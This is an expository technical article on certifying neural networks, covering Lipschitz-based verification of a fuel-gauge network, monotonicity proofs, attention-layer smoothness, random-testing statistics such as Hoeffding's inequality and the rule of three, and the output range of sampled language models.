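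The fuel gauge has a real counterpart in Zakrzewski's patent, *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, which applied this kind of reasoning to networks that measure the fuel in aircraft tanks. The European Patent Office (2003) dates the original US application to 16 December 1999.

Fuel-gauging software traditionally stored a tank's geometry in a look-up table of fuel quantities for a grid of input values, and interpolated between them. In one version, three inputs describe the plane of the fuel's surface. As with ACAS Xu, a small network can replace a bulky table, but networks had a reputation for unpredictability that made flight software containing them hard to certify. Zakrzewski attributes this reputation to people confusing training, which can be unpredictable, with the trained network, which always gives the same output for the same input.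 An engineer can therefore verify the trained network without considering how it was trained.

For certification, the patent finds only one substantial difference between a table and a network. An interpolated value always lies between the smallest and largest entries at the corners of its grid cell, so an inspector can read the bounds on a table's output directly from its entries. A network's weights don't show its bounds in this way. Zakrzewski's method computes them as follows:

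1. Set a lower and an upper limit for each input. If an input falls outside the resulting box, the software moves it to a nearby point inside, just as it would for the table.
2. Divide the box into cells and run the network at every corner. With five grid values for one input and four for another, there are 12 cells and 20 tests.
3. Compute a Lipschitz constant K from the weights. For one hidden layer, K = g Σ |vₖ|·‖wₖ‖, where g is the steepest slope of the activation, wₖ lists the weights into hidden neuron k, and vₖ is the weight from that neuron to the output.
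4. In each cell, average the outputs at the corners to get ȳ. Every output in the cell lies between ȳ − KD and ȳ + KD, where D is the largest average distance from any point in the cell to its corners.
5. Take the lowest and the highest of these bounds over all the cells.

This gives an outer bound on the network's range, and smaller cells tighten it. Since the range doesn't show how accurate the outputs are, Zakrzewski also bounds the error, which is the network's output minus the table's.

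The error bound uses slopes as well as values. The network's gradient has its own Lipschitz constant K′, which limits how quickly the slope can change, and the interpolated table has a similar constant K″ within each cell. The test cells must fit inside the table's cells, because the table's slope jumps at their edges. The error anywhere in a cell is then at most

ē + GD + ½(K′ + K″)D₂.

Here ē is the average error at the corners, G bounds how steeply the error rises from a corner into the cell, and D₂ is the largest average squared distance from a point in the cell to its corners. A similar formula gives the lower bound.

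Using the slopes can make the bound much tighter. With a single input, cells 0.02 wide and K = 10, D is 0.01 and step 4 locates each output to within 0.1. If the slopes of the network and the table differ by at most 0.2 at the corners, and K′ and K″ add up to 100, the error exceeds its average at the corners by at most 0.002 + 0.01 = 0.012. Halving the width of the cells reduces the 0.01 term to a quarter.

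Zakrzewski considers the network equivalent to the table if the error bounds are close enough to zero, and argues that the network should then be certifiable whenever the table is. The table could still be wrong, as in collision avoidance, and the network would then repeat its errors.

The patent also covers a more complex gauge, which estimates fuel mass from several noisy sensor readings, such as pressure, temperature, acceleration and ultrasound travel time. No table lists the correct mass for each set of readings. The readings are also correlated, so some combinations can't occur even when each reading is within its own range. Zakrzewski therefore describes the tank by its *state*: two attitude angles, the height of the fuel surface, the fuel temperature and the magnitude of the acceleration. These can vary independently. For each state x, a simulation computes the noise-free sensor readings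 ψ(x) and the true mass φ(x).

The network's estimate is f(ψ(x) + ζ), where ζ is the sensor noise. The method compares f(ψ(x)) with φ(x) cell by cell, then widens the bounds on each side by K times the largest possible noise. If K is 3 and the noise is at most 0.01, each side widens by 0.03, and a finer grid cannot remove this margin.

The guarantee holds only if the true state lies within the box, the noise stays within its stated limits, and the simulation describes the tank and its sensors accurately. Engineers who expect some error in the simulated readings can raise the noise limits to allow for it. Zakrzewski accepts that certifying such a gauge may also require certifying the simulation and the physical sensors. If these requirements are met, an engineer could prove that the estimate is always within some margin of the true fuel level, which is the specification that matters to a driver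 or pilot.

The method applies to networks with fixed weights and no memory of earlier inputs. In the conference paper *Verification of a trained neural network accuracy*, Zakrzewski (2001) gives overtraining as a reason for such checks, since a network that fits its training data too closely may misbehave elsewhere. *Verification and validation of neural networks for safety-critical applications* extends the approach to networks built from polynomials. Its methods became the basis of a software tool that the US Federal Aviation Administration was then qualifying. But in *Randomized approach to verification of neural networks*, Zakrzewski (2004) acknowledges that the deterministic method is limited to problems with few inputs, because the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The paper investigates random testing instead.

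### Certifying that an output only rises

Some properties can be checked without a table of right answers. For example, a bank may require that a better credit history never lowers an applicant's chance of a loan. This requirement, called *monotonicity*, holds if the network's partial derivative with respect to credit history is positive throughout the domain. *A Mathematical Certification for Positivity Conditions in Neural Networks* (Polo-Molina, Alfaya and Portela, 2024) presents an algorithm, LipVor, that can prove this from finitely many evaluations.

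LipVor takes a function h, here the partial derivative, and a Lipschitz constant L for it. If h(p) is positive at a test point p, then h is also positive everywhere within a distance of less than h(p)/L, because h changes by at most L per unit of distance. This region is the test point's certified ball. The algorithm assigns every input to its nearest test point, which divides the domain into *Voronoi cells*. If each certified ball reaches the farthest corner of its cell, the balls cover the domain and the proof is complete. Otherwise, LipVor adds a test at one of the corners the balls don't reach and repeats the check.

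Compactness guarantees that this can succeed. A continuous function that is positive on a compact domain has a positive minimum, so the balls can't become arbitrarily small. The user chooses a threshold ε, and LipVor either certifies that h is positive or finds a point where h is below ε. The number of points N it needs satisfies

N ≤ Vol(Ω̄) / Vol(B(ε/2L)),

where B(ε/2L) is a ball of radius ε/2L and Ω̄ is the domain enlarged by that radius on all sides. The reason is that LipVor never places two tests closer together than ε/L. Balls of half that radius around the tests therefore don't overlap, and only so many fit in the enlarged domain.

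Polo-Molina and colleagues tried LipVor on a network that predicts the temperature of a rod heated at both ends. The temperature should rise with time everywhere. They trained the network on noisy simulated measurements. With L bounded by 17.58, LipVor found the first counterexample after 22 iterations. After 700 iterations, it had found 36 counterexamples and certified 66.2 per cent of the domain. The researchers then trained the network further with penalties at the counterexamples, and LipVor certified the whole domain in 581 iterations.

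The other network rates job candidates from four scores given by psychologists, and a higher score should never lower the rating. L was at most 0.91, and LipVor proved monotonicity in all four inputs after 423 iterations. With ε = 0.1, the value used in training, the general limit is about 33,000 points. LipVor needed far fewer because it uses larger balls where the derivative is well above zero, while a uniform grid has the same spacing everywhere. The worst case still grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and for ten inputs with the same L and ε, the limit would be about 4 trillion points.

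LipVor proves that a network is monotone, which is a relation between its outputs, so the network can still rate every candidate far too low. Zakrzewski's method bounds each output's distance from a reference value. Polo-Molina and colleagues describe LipVor as a method for black-box models, but they computed L from their networks' weights. Their bound also requires smooth activations such as the sigmoid, because the derivative of a ReLU network jumps.

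### Bounding the Lipschitz constant

Test results can't supply L, because the steepest slope an engineer observes is only a lower bound on it. The spike network, for example, has slope 0 at all 101 test points. An upper bound has to come from the weights, and computing the smallest valid L exactly is NP-hard even for ordinary networks.

The simplest upper bound treats each layer separately. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, state it as

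L ≤ ‖W₁‖·‖W₂‖·…·‖W_K‖,

where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which the weight matrix W can lengthen a vector. The activations add nothing, because ReLU, the sigmoid and other common choices never increase the distance between two numbers. The product is often much too large. For example, suppose one layer multiplies two quantities by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. The product of the norms is 100, but without activations the two layers together change nothing, so the true constant is 1.

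A tighter method considers all the layers together in a *semidefinite program*, an optimisation problem whose unknowns form matrices. Solving one large program becomes too slow for deep networks, so *ECLipsE*, by Xu and Sivaranjani, splits it into small problems solved layer by layer. For deeper networks, this was up to several thousand times faster than earlier methods, with similar or better bounds.

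Those bounds hold for all inputs. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) instead computes a constant for a small region. Within that region, each neuron receives a limited range of values, so the slope of its activation may vary much less than the usual 0 to 1. For example, a ReLU neuron that is off throughout the region has slope 0 and contributes nothing.

The product of norms can be far larger than the local constant. For a network with 30 layers of 128 neurons, the product was 3.07 × 10¹⁰, while the slope at the centre of the region was 0.0015. No valid bound can be lower than that slope, and the two tightest variants of the new method came close to it once the region was small enough. With the product bound, one test fixes the output to within 0.1 only for inputs within about 3 × 10⁻¹² of the tested one, whereas with the local constant one test is enough for the whole small region.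 But each local constant is valid only in its own region, so covering a large domain takes many calculations, and the number of regions can again grow exponentially with the number of input variables.

Xu and Sivaranjani also compared two classifiers of handwritten digits with the same architecture, each at least 98 per cent accurate. One was trained with a penalty on steep slopes. That classifier had smaller local constants and made fewer mistakes at every size of deliberate input disturbance they tried. As in the certifier that Murray tested, the winning margin and a Lipschitz constant together give a certified distance for each image. On the penalised classifier, these distances were on average 6.14 times larger with local constants than with the product of norms. The guarantees cover only the neighbourhoods of particular images, which make up a tiny part of the domain.

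### Why self-attention has no global constant

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, use a layer called *self-attention*. It takes one vector per token and replaces each vector with a weighted average of transformed versions of all of them. The weights depend on dot products between the vectors. Kim and colleagues prove that no single Lipschitz constant holds for this layer over all inputs.

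Their argument is easiest to follow with single numbers x₁, …, x_N instead of vectors. The output for position i is a weighted average of the numbers, with weights proportional to exp(a·xᵢ·xⱼ) for a fixed a. If xᵢ = 0, all the weights equal 1/N. The rate at which the output changes with xᵢ is then

a × (variance of the numbers) + 1/N.

With a = 1, the rate is 67 for the numbers 0, 10 and −10, and 6,667 for 0, 100 and −100. The rate has no upper limit because the variance has none.

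The layer does have a Lipschitz constant on a compact set of inputs, but the constant depends on how large the inputs can be. Kim and colleagues therefore propose a variant that computes the attention weights from distances instead of dot products, and prove a bound on its Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs. The bound grows slightly faster than the square root of the sequence length.

*On the Regularity of Attention* (Vuckovic, Baratin and Tachet des Combes, 2021) later proved that standard attention is Lipschitz on compact sets and estimated the constant. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) shows that for sequences of length n the constant is at most a fixed multiple of √n. For reasonable lengths this growth rate can't be improved, so a text 100 times as long can allow an output change about ten times as large for the same input change. For much longer sequences,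 the paper derives bounds that don't depend on n. Experiments with the language models BERT and GPT-2 support the theory.

*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers (2025)* notes that all existing upper bounds require bounded inputs, but says this is not a major limitation because a real model's input space is finite. Bounded inputs are enough for a Lipschitz constant to exist, but a useful certificate also needs that constant to be small. According to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning (2026)*, the bound for standard attention grows with both sequence length and input size. Even with a small constant, a test grid would be infeasible because BERT and GPT-2 represent every token by hundreds of numbers.

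### Perfect scores and unstable networks

Without a usable bound on L, engineers might rely on a network's scores on training and validation data. Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues (2023), in *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning*, prove that perfect scores on both can hide severe instability. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The network sorts inputs from the cube [−1, 1]ⁿ, with n at least 2, into two classes.
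- It has at least two layers, and the first has at least 2n neurons.
- The activation is constant up to some point and strictly rising or falling after it, as ReLU is.
- The last step compares a score with zero and returns 1 if the score is zero or more, and 0 otherwise.
- Examples from different classes are always at least a fixed distance apart.

Under these assumptions, there are infinitely many data distributions for which two networks of the same architecture both classify every training and validation example correctly but differ in stability. Arbitrarily small disturbances change the first network's answer on nearly half of the examples, while the second network keeps its answer on every example for all disturbances up to a certain size. With 10,000 examples, the probability that the first network is unstable on at least 4,800 of them is over 99.9 per cent.

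Both networks have zero loss on these examples, so a training procedure that only minimises this loss can't distinguish between them. Their weights can even be almost identical.

This can happen when a network returns 1 for inputs inside the n-dimensional cube where every coordinate lies between −1/√n and 1/√n, and 0 for all others. An example at a corner of the cube gets the answer 1. After a small random shift, it stays inside the cube only if all n coordinates move inwards, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. When n = 20, all but about one in a million such shifts change the answer. The probability of a change here, 1 − 1/2ⁿ, equals the theorem's lower bound on the probability that a random disturbance changes the answer on an unstable example.

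A small Lipschitz constant L before the final comparison doesn't prevent this. Multiplying all the scores by a tiny positive number can make L as small as one likes without changing any answer. It also shrinks the margins by the same factor, so a certificate that compares the margin with L is unaffected. At the corner of the cube the score is zero, so such a certificate correctly gives no guarantee there. The theorem thus limits what engineers can conclude from scores on data, but it doesn't rule out proofs that use the weights.

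The theorem is also about what can exist. Bastounis and colleagues construct special distributions in which some examples lie directly on the decision boundary, and they don't estimate how often ordinary training produces unstable networks on real data. Their result doesn't cover sigmoid networks. It also doesn't apply to the fuel gauge, which returns a number without a final comparison, but a low-fuel light that switches on below a reading of 0.1 does make such a comparison.

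Training on disturbed copies of each example might remove the instability, but it would require checking every point in a small ball around each example, which can be overwhelming when the number of inputs, n, is large. Even a network that is certifiably stable on all the available data may be unstable on new data. Bastounis and colleagues show that, for some distributions, such a network is unstable on a future example with probability k/2ⁿ⁺¹, where k depends on the distribution. With 20 inputs and k = 1, that is one example in about 2.1 million, and a data set of 10,000 examples has about a 1 in 210 chance of containing one.

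## What a known range adds to random testing

The number of tests needed to cover a domain grows exponentially with the number of input variables. Random testing avoids this growth, but it only estimates the network's average score over a distribution of inputs and can't guarantee the score on any single input. The engineer draws inputs at random from that distribution, scores the network's output on each, and averages the scores.

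The spike network *s* passed 101 evenly spaced tests, although its output exceeds the limit of 0.1 on 0.72 per cent of inputs. If inputs are equally likely across the domain, 101 random tests miss the spike about 48 per cent of the time, and 1,000 random tests miss it less than 0.1 per cent of the time. If the spike were a thousand times narrower, even 18,445 random tests would usually miss it, but the output would exceed the limit on fewer than one input in 100,000.

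### Hoeffding's inequality

A known range helps because the error of a sample average depends on how large a single score can be. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the losses on n independent tests, where the loss Xᵢ always lies between aᵢ and bᵢ. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives the bound as

P(|Sₙ − E[Sₙ]| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2t² / Σ(bᵢ − aᵢ)²).

Here P means probability, Sₙ is the sum of the n losses, E[Sₙ] is its expected value, t is any positive number, and Σ adds up the squared widths of the n ranges. In testing, all the losses usually have the same limits a and b and the same expected value μ, which is the true average loss. Dividing by n and writing ε for t/n gives

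P(|X̄ − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε² / (b − a)²),

where X̄ is the average loss in the tests and ε is the accuracy the engineer wants. The right-hand side is at most α once

n ≥ (b − a)² ln(2/α) / (2ε²).

Suppose the loss lies in [0, 1] and the engineer wants to estimate the average to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, so that α = 0.05. Since ln 40 is about 3.689, she needs 3.689/0.0002, or 18,445 tests. If the range of the loss is ten times as wide, she needs 100 times as many, about 1.84 million.

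The formula doesn't contain the number of inputs, the number of weights or the Lipschitz constant. A grid for a 784-pixel image needed about 10¹³³² tests, whereas 18,445 random images are enough to estimate the average loss. Random tests can also distinguish the networks f(x) = x and g(x) = 1 − x, which have the same output range. With evenly spread inputs, their average errors are 0 and 0.5, and 185 tests of each network are enough to estimate its average error to within 0.1. To measure the errors, the engineer needs the right answer for every test.

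The tests must be independent draws from the distribution of interest, since an average over a different distribution may be irrelevant in service. The engineer must also choose the network before drawing the tests. If she tests 100 candidates on the same sample and keeps the best, its result may be partly due to luck. Dividing α by 100 corrects for this but raises the number of tests needed to about 41,500.

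### Why the limit has to be known

*The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* (Bahadur and Savage, 1956) proved that, without a limit on the loss, no formula of this kind can work for a broad class of distributions. *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) lists three conditions on the class: every distribution in it has a finite mean, every real number is the mean of some distribution in it, and any mixture of two distributions in it is also in it.

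If a method always returns a bounded confidence interval for even one distribution in such a class, then for other distributions in the class, the probability that the interval contains the true mean can be arbitrarily small. The proof mixes a small amount of a distant distribution into an ordinary one. The mixture can have any mean, but a sample from it will almost always look like a sample from the ordinary distribution.

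For losses, which are never negative, a similar argument rules out a useful upper limit. Suppose a method returns the limit U when all n test losses are zero. Let the loss be (U + 1)/p with probability p and zero otherwise, where p is small enough that all n losses are zero in 99 per cent of test runs. The true average loss is U + 1, so the limit U is too low in those runs.

A network might cause a loss of one million with probability one in a million, and no loss otherwise. Its average loss would be 1. The probability that 10,000 random tests all show zero loss is (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, about 99 per cent. If they do, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval, the sample average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from 0 to 0 and excludes the true average. The *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the test results, fails in the same way because every new sample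 also consists of zeros.

The loss in this example has only two possible values, so the set of losses is compact. That doesn't help an engineer who doesn't know the larger value. If she knows that no loss exceeds one million, Hoeffding's inequality applies again, but after 10,000 tests with zero loss, it gives an upper limit of about 13,600 on the average loss. Estimating the average to within 1 would take about 1.8 trillion tests.

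Romano and Wolf (2000), in *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency*, therefore assume nothing about the distribution's shape except that it lies on a known compact set, [0, 1]. Even then, the textbook interval has no guaranteed coverage, because a loss of 1 can be rare enough to be missing from most samples. They construct an interval that has guaranteed coverage for every sample size. As the sample grows, it becomes as narrow as the textbook interval, and they prove that no interval with guaranteed coverage can be narrower in the limit.

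At 95 per cent confidence, Hoeffding's interval extends about 1.36/√n on each side of the average loss, where n is the number of tests. If losses are spread evenly over [0, 1], the best possible figure is about 0.57/√n, so Hoeffding's inequality requires nearly six times as many tests as an ideal method for the same width. However, it lets the engineer calculate the number of tests before seeing any data.

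### From bounded outputs to a bounded loss

Hoeffding's inequality uses the range of the loss. A bound on the outputs limits that range only if the loss can't become large while the outputs stay within the bound.

The fuel gauge's reading and the true level both lie in [0, 1], so the absolute and squared errors do too. More generally, the extreme value theorem guarantees a largest loss if the pairs of output and right answer form a compact set and the loss is continuous on it. But applying Hoeffding's inequality requires a numerical bound, which the theorem doesn't provide.

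A computed output range adds little here to what the sigmoid already guarantees. With readings between 0.03 and 0.98, the error is at most 0.98 instead of 1, which reduces the number of tests from 18,445 to about 17,700. A proof that limits the error itself helps far more. If a cell-by-cell analysis shows that the gauge is never wrong by more than 0.1, then 185 tests are enough to estimate the average error to within 0.01.

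The computed range matters more for the *logarithmic loss*, which is common in training classifiers. If a network assigns probability q to the right answer, its loss is −ln q. Although q lies between 0 and 1, the loss has no upper limit. It is 6.9 for q = 0.001, 13.8 for q = 0.000001, and infinite for q = 0. Suppose a verification tool proves that the probability a network assigns to "yes" stays between 0.03 and 0.98 throughout the operating domain. The loss is then at most 3.5 when the right answer is "yes" and 3.9 when it is "no", and about 280,000 random tests are enough to estimate the average loss to within 0.01. The sigmoid's limits of 0 and 1 would give no such guarantee, and neither would the largest loss in a sample.

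Bounded outputs don't bound the loss if the correct answers have no limit on their size. An insurer can cap a network's predictions of storm damage at 10 million, but if a storm causes 500 million in damage, the error is at least 490 million.

The loss can also exceed any limit on the output if it measures harm. On a scale from 0 (empty) to 1 (full), a fuel gauge that shows a full tank when the tank is empty has an error of 1, whatever happens to the vehicle afterwards. If the loss is the cost of the resulting accident, the engineer needs a limit on that cost and can't derive it from the network's weights.

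### Small variance and large errors

A known range also limits the *variance*, the average squared distance of a quantity from its mean. By Popoviciu's inequality, a quantity X that always lies between m and M satisfies

Var(X) ≤ (M − m)² / 4.

Equality holds when X equals m half the time and M the other half. For the gauge's range of 0.03 to 0.98, the readings have a variance of at most 0.226, and so a standard deviation of at most 0.475, however the inputs are distributed.

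Applying this inequality to the loss gives another way to plan random tests. The variance of an average of n independent losses is the variance of one loss divided by n. Chebyshev's inequality limits the probability that the average falls k or more standard deviations from its mean to 1/k². For a loss in [0, 1] and the same accuracy and confidence as before, the two inequalities together require 50,000 tests. Hoeffding's inequality uses the same information about the range and requires only 18,445.

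Low variance, like a narrow range, does not show that a network is accurate, because variance measures how far outputs fall from their own average, not from the right answer. The network that always returns 0.5 has an output variance of zero even when the right answer is far from 0.5. When true levels are spread evenly from 0 to 1, f and g both have an output variance of 1/12, but the average squared error is 0 for f and 1/3 for g.

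Low variance in the errors isn't enough either. A gauge that always reads 0.2 too high has an error variance of zero, but its average squared error is 0.04, because the average squared error equals the variance of the error plus the square of the average error.

### Counting failures

Many requirements are pass or fail, such as whether the reading is within 0.05 of the true level. If a failure counts as 1 and a pass as 0, the loss lies in [0, 1] by definition and its average is the probability of failure, p. The tester doesn't need an output range, so knowing one doesn't reduce the number of tests. The same applies when a judge marks a language model's answers as harmful or harmless.

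Hoeffding's inequality works for such tests, but the *Clopper-Pearson interval* is usually much narrower because it uses the exact probability of each number of failures. Suppose k of n tests fail. The upper end of the 95 per cent interval is the failure probability p at which the chance of k or fewer failures is 2.5 per cent. The lower end is the p at which the chance of k or more failures is 2.5 per cent, or 0 if k is 0. For 10 failures in 1,000 tests, the interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 per cent, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 1 per cent plus or minus 4.3 percentage points.

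The calculation is simplest when nothing fails and the engineer wants only an upper limit. The probability of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the engineer can say with 95 per cent confidence that p is at most about 0.3 per cent. After 18,445 she can say 0.016 per cent, whereas a one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.9 per cent.

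This *rule of three* also lowers the upper limit in the example with the loss of one million. If the loss is zero in all 10,000 tests, the probability of any loss is at most about 0.0003. Multiplying that by the largest possible loss gives an upper limit of 300 for the average loss, which is far below 13,600 but still 300 times the true value.

### The burden of very low failure rates

Under the rule of three, the gauge needs about three million tests without a failure to support a limit of one failure in a million readings. That takes 35 days at one reading a second. If failures occur at a constant rate per hour, the same rule applies to hours. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe railway levels that range from one hazard per 100,000 hours to one per 100 million hours. Supporting the least demanding level would take 34 years of failure-free operation on one machine, and supporting the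 most demanding would take about 34,000 years.

Aviation sets even lower limits on the probability of failure. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system that may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. Engineers would wait 1.14 million years on average for the first failure if they tested one copy, and 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

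Fixing faults during testing doesn't avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to an experiment in which a program's failure probability fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 per input over six stages of repair. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target once programmers had removed 23 faults. But the last of these would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

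Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar result with *Bayesian* statistics, which starts from a prior belief and updates it with evidence. For an observer who begins with no information about the failure rate, the probability that a system runs for another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, there is therefore an even chance of another 1,000 without failure. An observer must already have seen a billion failure-free hours to expect an even chance of a billion more. Anyone who claims that chance after a short test is relying almost entirely on prior belief, which needs its own justification.

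Littlewood and Strigini argue that engineers can't assume continuity to infer how a digital system behaves between tested inputs, because such systems generally jump from one output to another. The fuel gauge is an exception if its weights give a usable Lipschitz constant. A proof based on that constant can support a claim that no feasible number of separate random tests could.

Fast simulation also reduces the time testing takes. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that processes ten inputs a second may fail on at most about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ of them to meet the ten-hour target. By the rule of three, showing this requires about 10¹⁵ tests without a failure. A computer that could run a small network and check its answer a billion times a second would finish these tests in less than two weeks.

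The main doubt would then be whether the checking is reliable. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observe that as simulated tests become easier to run, it matters more whether engineers can trust the test equipment and the *test oracle*, the procedure that decides whether an answer is correct. If the fuel simulation misrepresents the tank in one state out of a billion, 10¹⁵ tests repeat the same mistake about a million times. Littlewood and Strigini also reject the fixed limits that others have attributed to them, such as 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand, because they think the strongest claim an engineer can support depends on the system and the available evidence.

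### Estimating the output set from random tests

Random testing can use a known range, and it can also produce an approximate one. Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty*, look for a set that contains the network's output with probability at least 1 − ε when the input follows a given distribution. Unlike an outer bound, such a set may leave out some possible outputs. If it lies inside the safe set, the output is safe with at least that probability.

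The method starts from a family of shapes, such as circles or ellipses, that p numbers describe. The analyst draws N independent inputs, runs the network on them, and finds a shape that contains all N outputs. An optimisation chooses the shape that stays furthest inside the safe set, with an adjustable penalty for size. If the optimisation is *convex*, meaning roughly that it has no false optima in which a search could get stuck, the chosen shape has the required property with probability at least 1 − δ once

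N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + p).

The analyst doesn't need the weights, a continuous network or a limit on the outputs. The number of tests depends on the complexity of the shape, not the size of the network. But the inputs must follow the assumed distribution, and the analyst must be able to sample from it.

Anderson and Sojoudi tried this on a ReLU network with five inputs, hidden layers of 35 and 30 neurons, two outputs and random weights. The inputs were distributed uniformly between 0.9 and 1.1. They fixed the proportions and direction of the ellipses, so each ellipse needed only three numbers, two for its centre and one for its size. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, the formula gives 291 tests. Each optimisation took about 15 seconds on a laptop, and all the resulting ellipses lay well inside the safe set.

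The guarantee is modest, because up to one output in ten may fall outside the ellipse. Reducing ε to 0.001 would take about 29,000 tests, and reducing it to 10⁻⁹ would take about 29 billion.

In a second experiment, the smallest circle containing a network's outputs could not prove the network safe, but a larger circle could. The outputs of this simple two-output network fill a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1). An output is safe if its second coordinate is at least −0.5, so every output is safe. The smallest circle around the triangle has its centre at (1, 0) and a radius of 1, so it extends down to −1, in the unsafe region. A larger circle with its centre at (1, 0.75) and a radius of 1.25 also contains the triangle but stays within the safe set. Anderson and Sojoudi's method found a suitable larger circle because it takes the safe set into account when choosing the shape.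 Finding the smallest circle first and then checking its safety would have failed to certify the network.

### "Bounding the Black Box"

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes certifying AI systems through random tests. A public authority first sets an acceptable probability of failure and describes the disturbances the system must tolerate, such as glare on a camera. The developer must then show that the probability of failure under these disturbances is below the limit. The two statistical tools for this, RoMA and gRoMA, need only the network's outputs.

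RoMA examines one input at a time:

1. Create many randomly disturbed copies of the input.
2. Run the network on each copy and record the highest confidence it gives to any wrong class.
3. Test whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, apply a standard transformation and test again.
4. Use the fitted curve to calculate the probability that a wrong class's confidence exceeds a chosen threshold.

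gRoMA repeats this for a random set of inputs from one category, such as images with a pedestrian, and averages the results. Each result is a probability and so lies in [0, 1], which allows gRoMA to use Hoeffding's inequality to limit the error of the average.

The evidence for RoMA comes from earlier experiments that Levy and Perl summarise. On collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons, its estimates differed by less than 1 per cent from those of an exact method. RoMA took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours and timed out after a day on slightly larger problems. When language models were given text with random typing errors, their scores often failed the normality test even after the transformation. RoMA still estimated robustness at 94.44 and 93.94 per cent in two cases where the true values were 94.61 and 93.84 per cent.

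An error of 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points is small for a robustness of 94 per cent, but it is at least a million times larger than a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, the figure Levy and Perl use for an automatic braking system. They explain how to divide this allowance among glare, scratches on the lens and sensor noise according to how often each occurs. They report no measurements for the braking example and leave a test on a real deployed system to future work.

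At such low probabilities, the result depends heavily on the assumption that the transformed scores follow a normal distribution. A normally distributed value exceeds the mean by six standard deviations with a probability of about 10⁻⁹, and a sample of a few thousand scores contains almost no information about values that far out. The fit can also only be approximate, because confidence scores can't exceed 1 and so have an upper limit even after the transformation, while a normal distribution has none.

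Suppose one disturbance in 10,000 triggers a confident wrong answer and the rest are harmless. A random sample of 1,000 disturbances misses the fault about 90 per cent of the time, and its scores may then fit a bell curve well enough to give an estimated failure probability of 10⁻⁹. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic fault and so certify an unsafe system. They suggest redefining the disturbances until the scores pass the normality test. The certificate then covers a narrower set of disturbances, and an analyst who tries enough definitions may find one that passes by chance.

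Hoeffding's inequality makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it requires far too many tests here. To limit the error of the average to 10⁻⁹ with 99 per cent confidence, gRoMA would have to examine about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images and run RoMA on each. Disturbing each image once and counting failures would take much less computation. About 4.6 billion tests without a failure would support the same limit with the same confidence, without assuming a bell curve.

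Even that limit would be per image, whereas the braking requirement is per hour. At ten images a second, if every wrong answer counted as a failure, the permitted error rate would be about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per image. A braking system that acts only after several consecutive detections could tolerate more errors, but then the developer would have to test sequences of images. gRoMA also uses only images that the network classifies correctly before any disturbance, so a network that overlooks one pedestrian in 20 on undisturbed images could still get an excellent score.

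## What is known about the output range of language models

A braking network returns one of a few labels, while a language model returns text. Anyone who knows the model's vocabulary and length limit can describe the set of possible texts without looking at its weights. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens per answer, there are (10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ full-length answers, and shorter ones add about 0.001 per cent to that number.

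This finite set is an outer bound for every model with the same vocabulary and length limit. It contains every correct answer that fits in 1,000 tokens, along with every wrong answer, libel and set of dangerous instructions that fits. Because some of these strings are unacceptable, the bound can't be used to prove a model safe. A useful outer bound would have to exclude some strings, and whether that is possible depends on how the model's tokens are chosen.

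### From bounded logits to possible strings

At each step, the model computes a logit zᵢ for every token i in its vocabulary of V tokens. The *softmax* function turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_V)).

In plain sampling, the program draws the next token at random with these probabilities. Suppose every logit lies in [−R, R]. The numerator is then at least e⁻ᴿ, and each of the V terms in the denominator is at most eᴿ, so

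pᵢ ≥ e⁻²ᴿ / V.

For R = 10 and V = 100,000, every token has a probability of at least 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁴. This holds after any prompt and any earlier tokens, so each string of 1,000 tokens has a probability of at least about 10⁻¹³⁶⁸⁶. Because this bound is above zero, the output range under plain sampling is the entire set of strings, regardless of how the model was trained, and any safety claim must be about probabilities.

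By the same reasoning, no token can have a probability above 1/(1 + (V − 1)e⁻²ᴿ), and this limit falls as the range of logits narrows. It is 0.9998 for R = 10 but only 0.18 for R = 5. A model with logits in [−5, 5] would sample a token other than the most likely one at least 82 per cent of the time, and could hardly write a coherent sentence.

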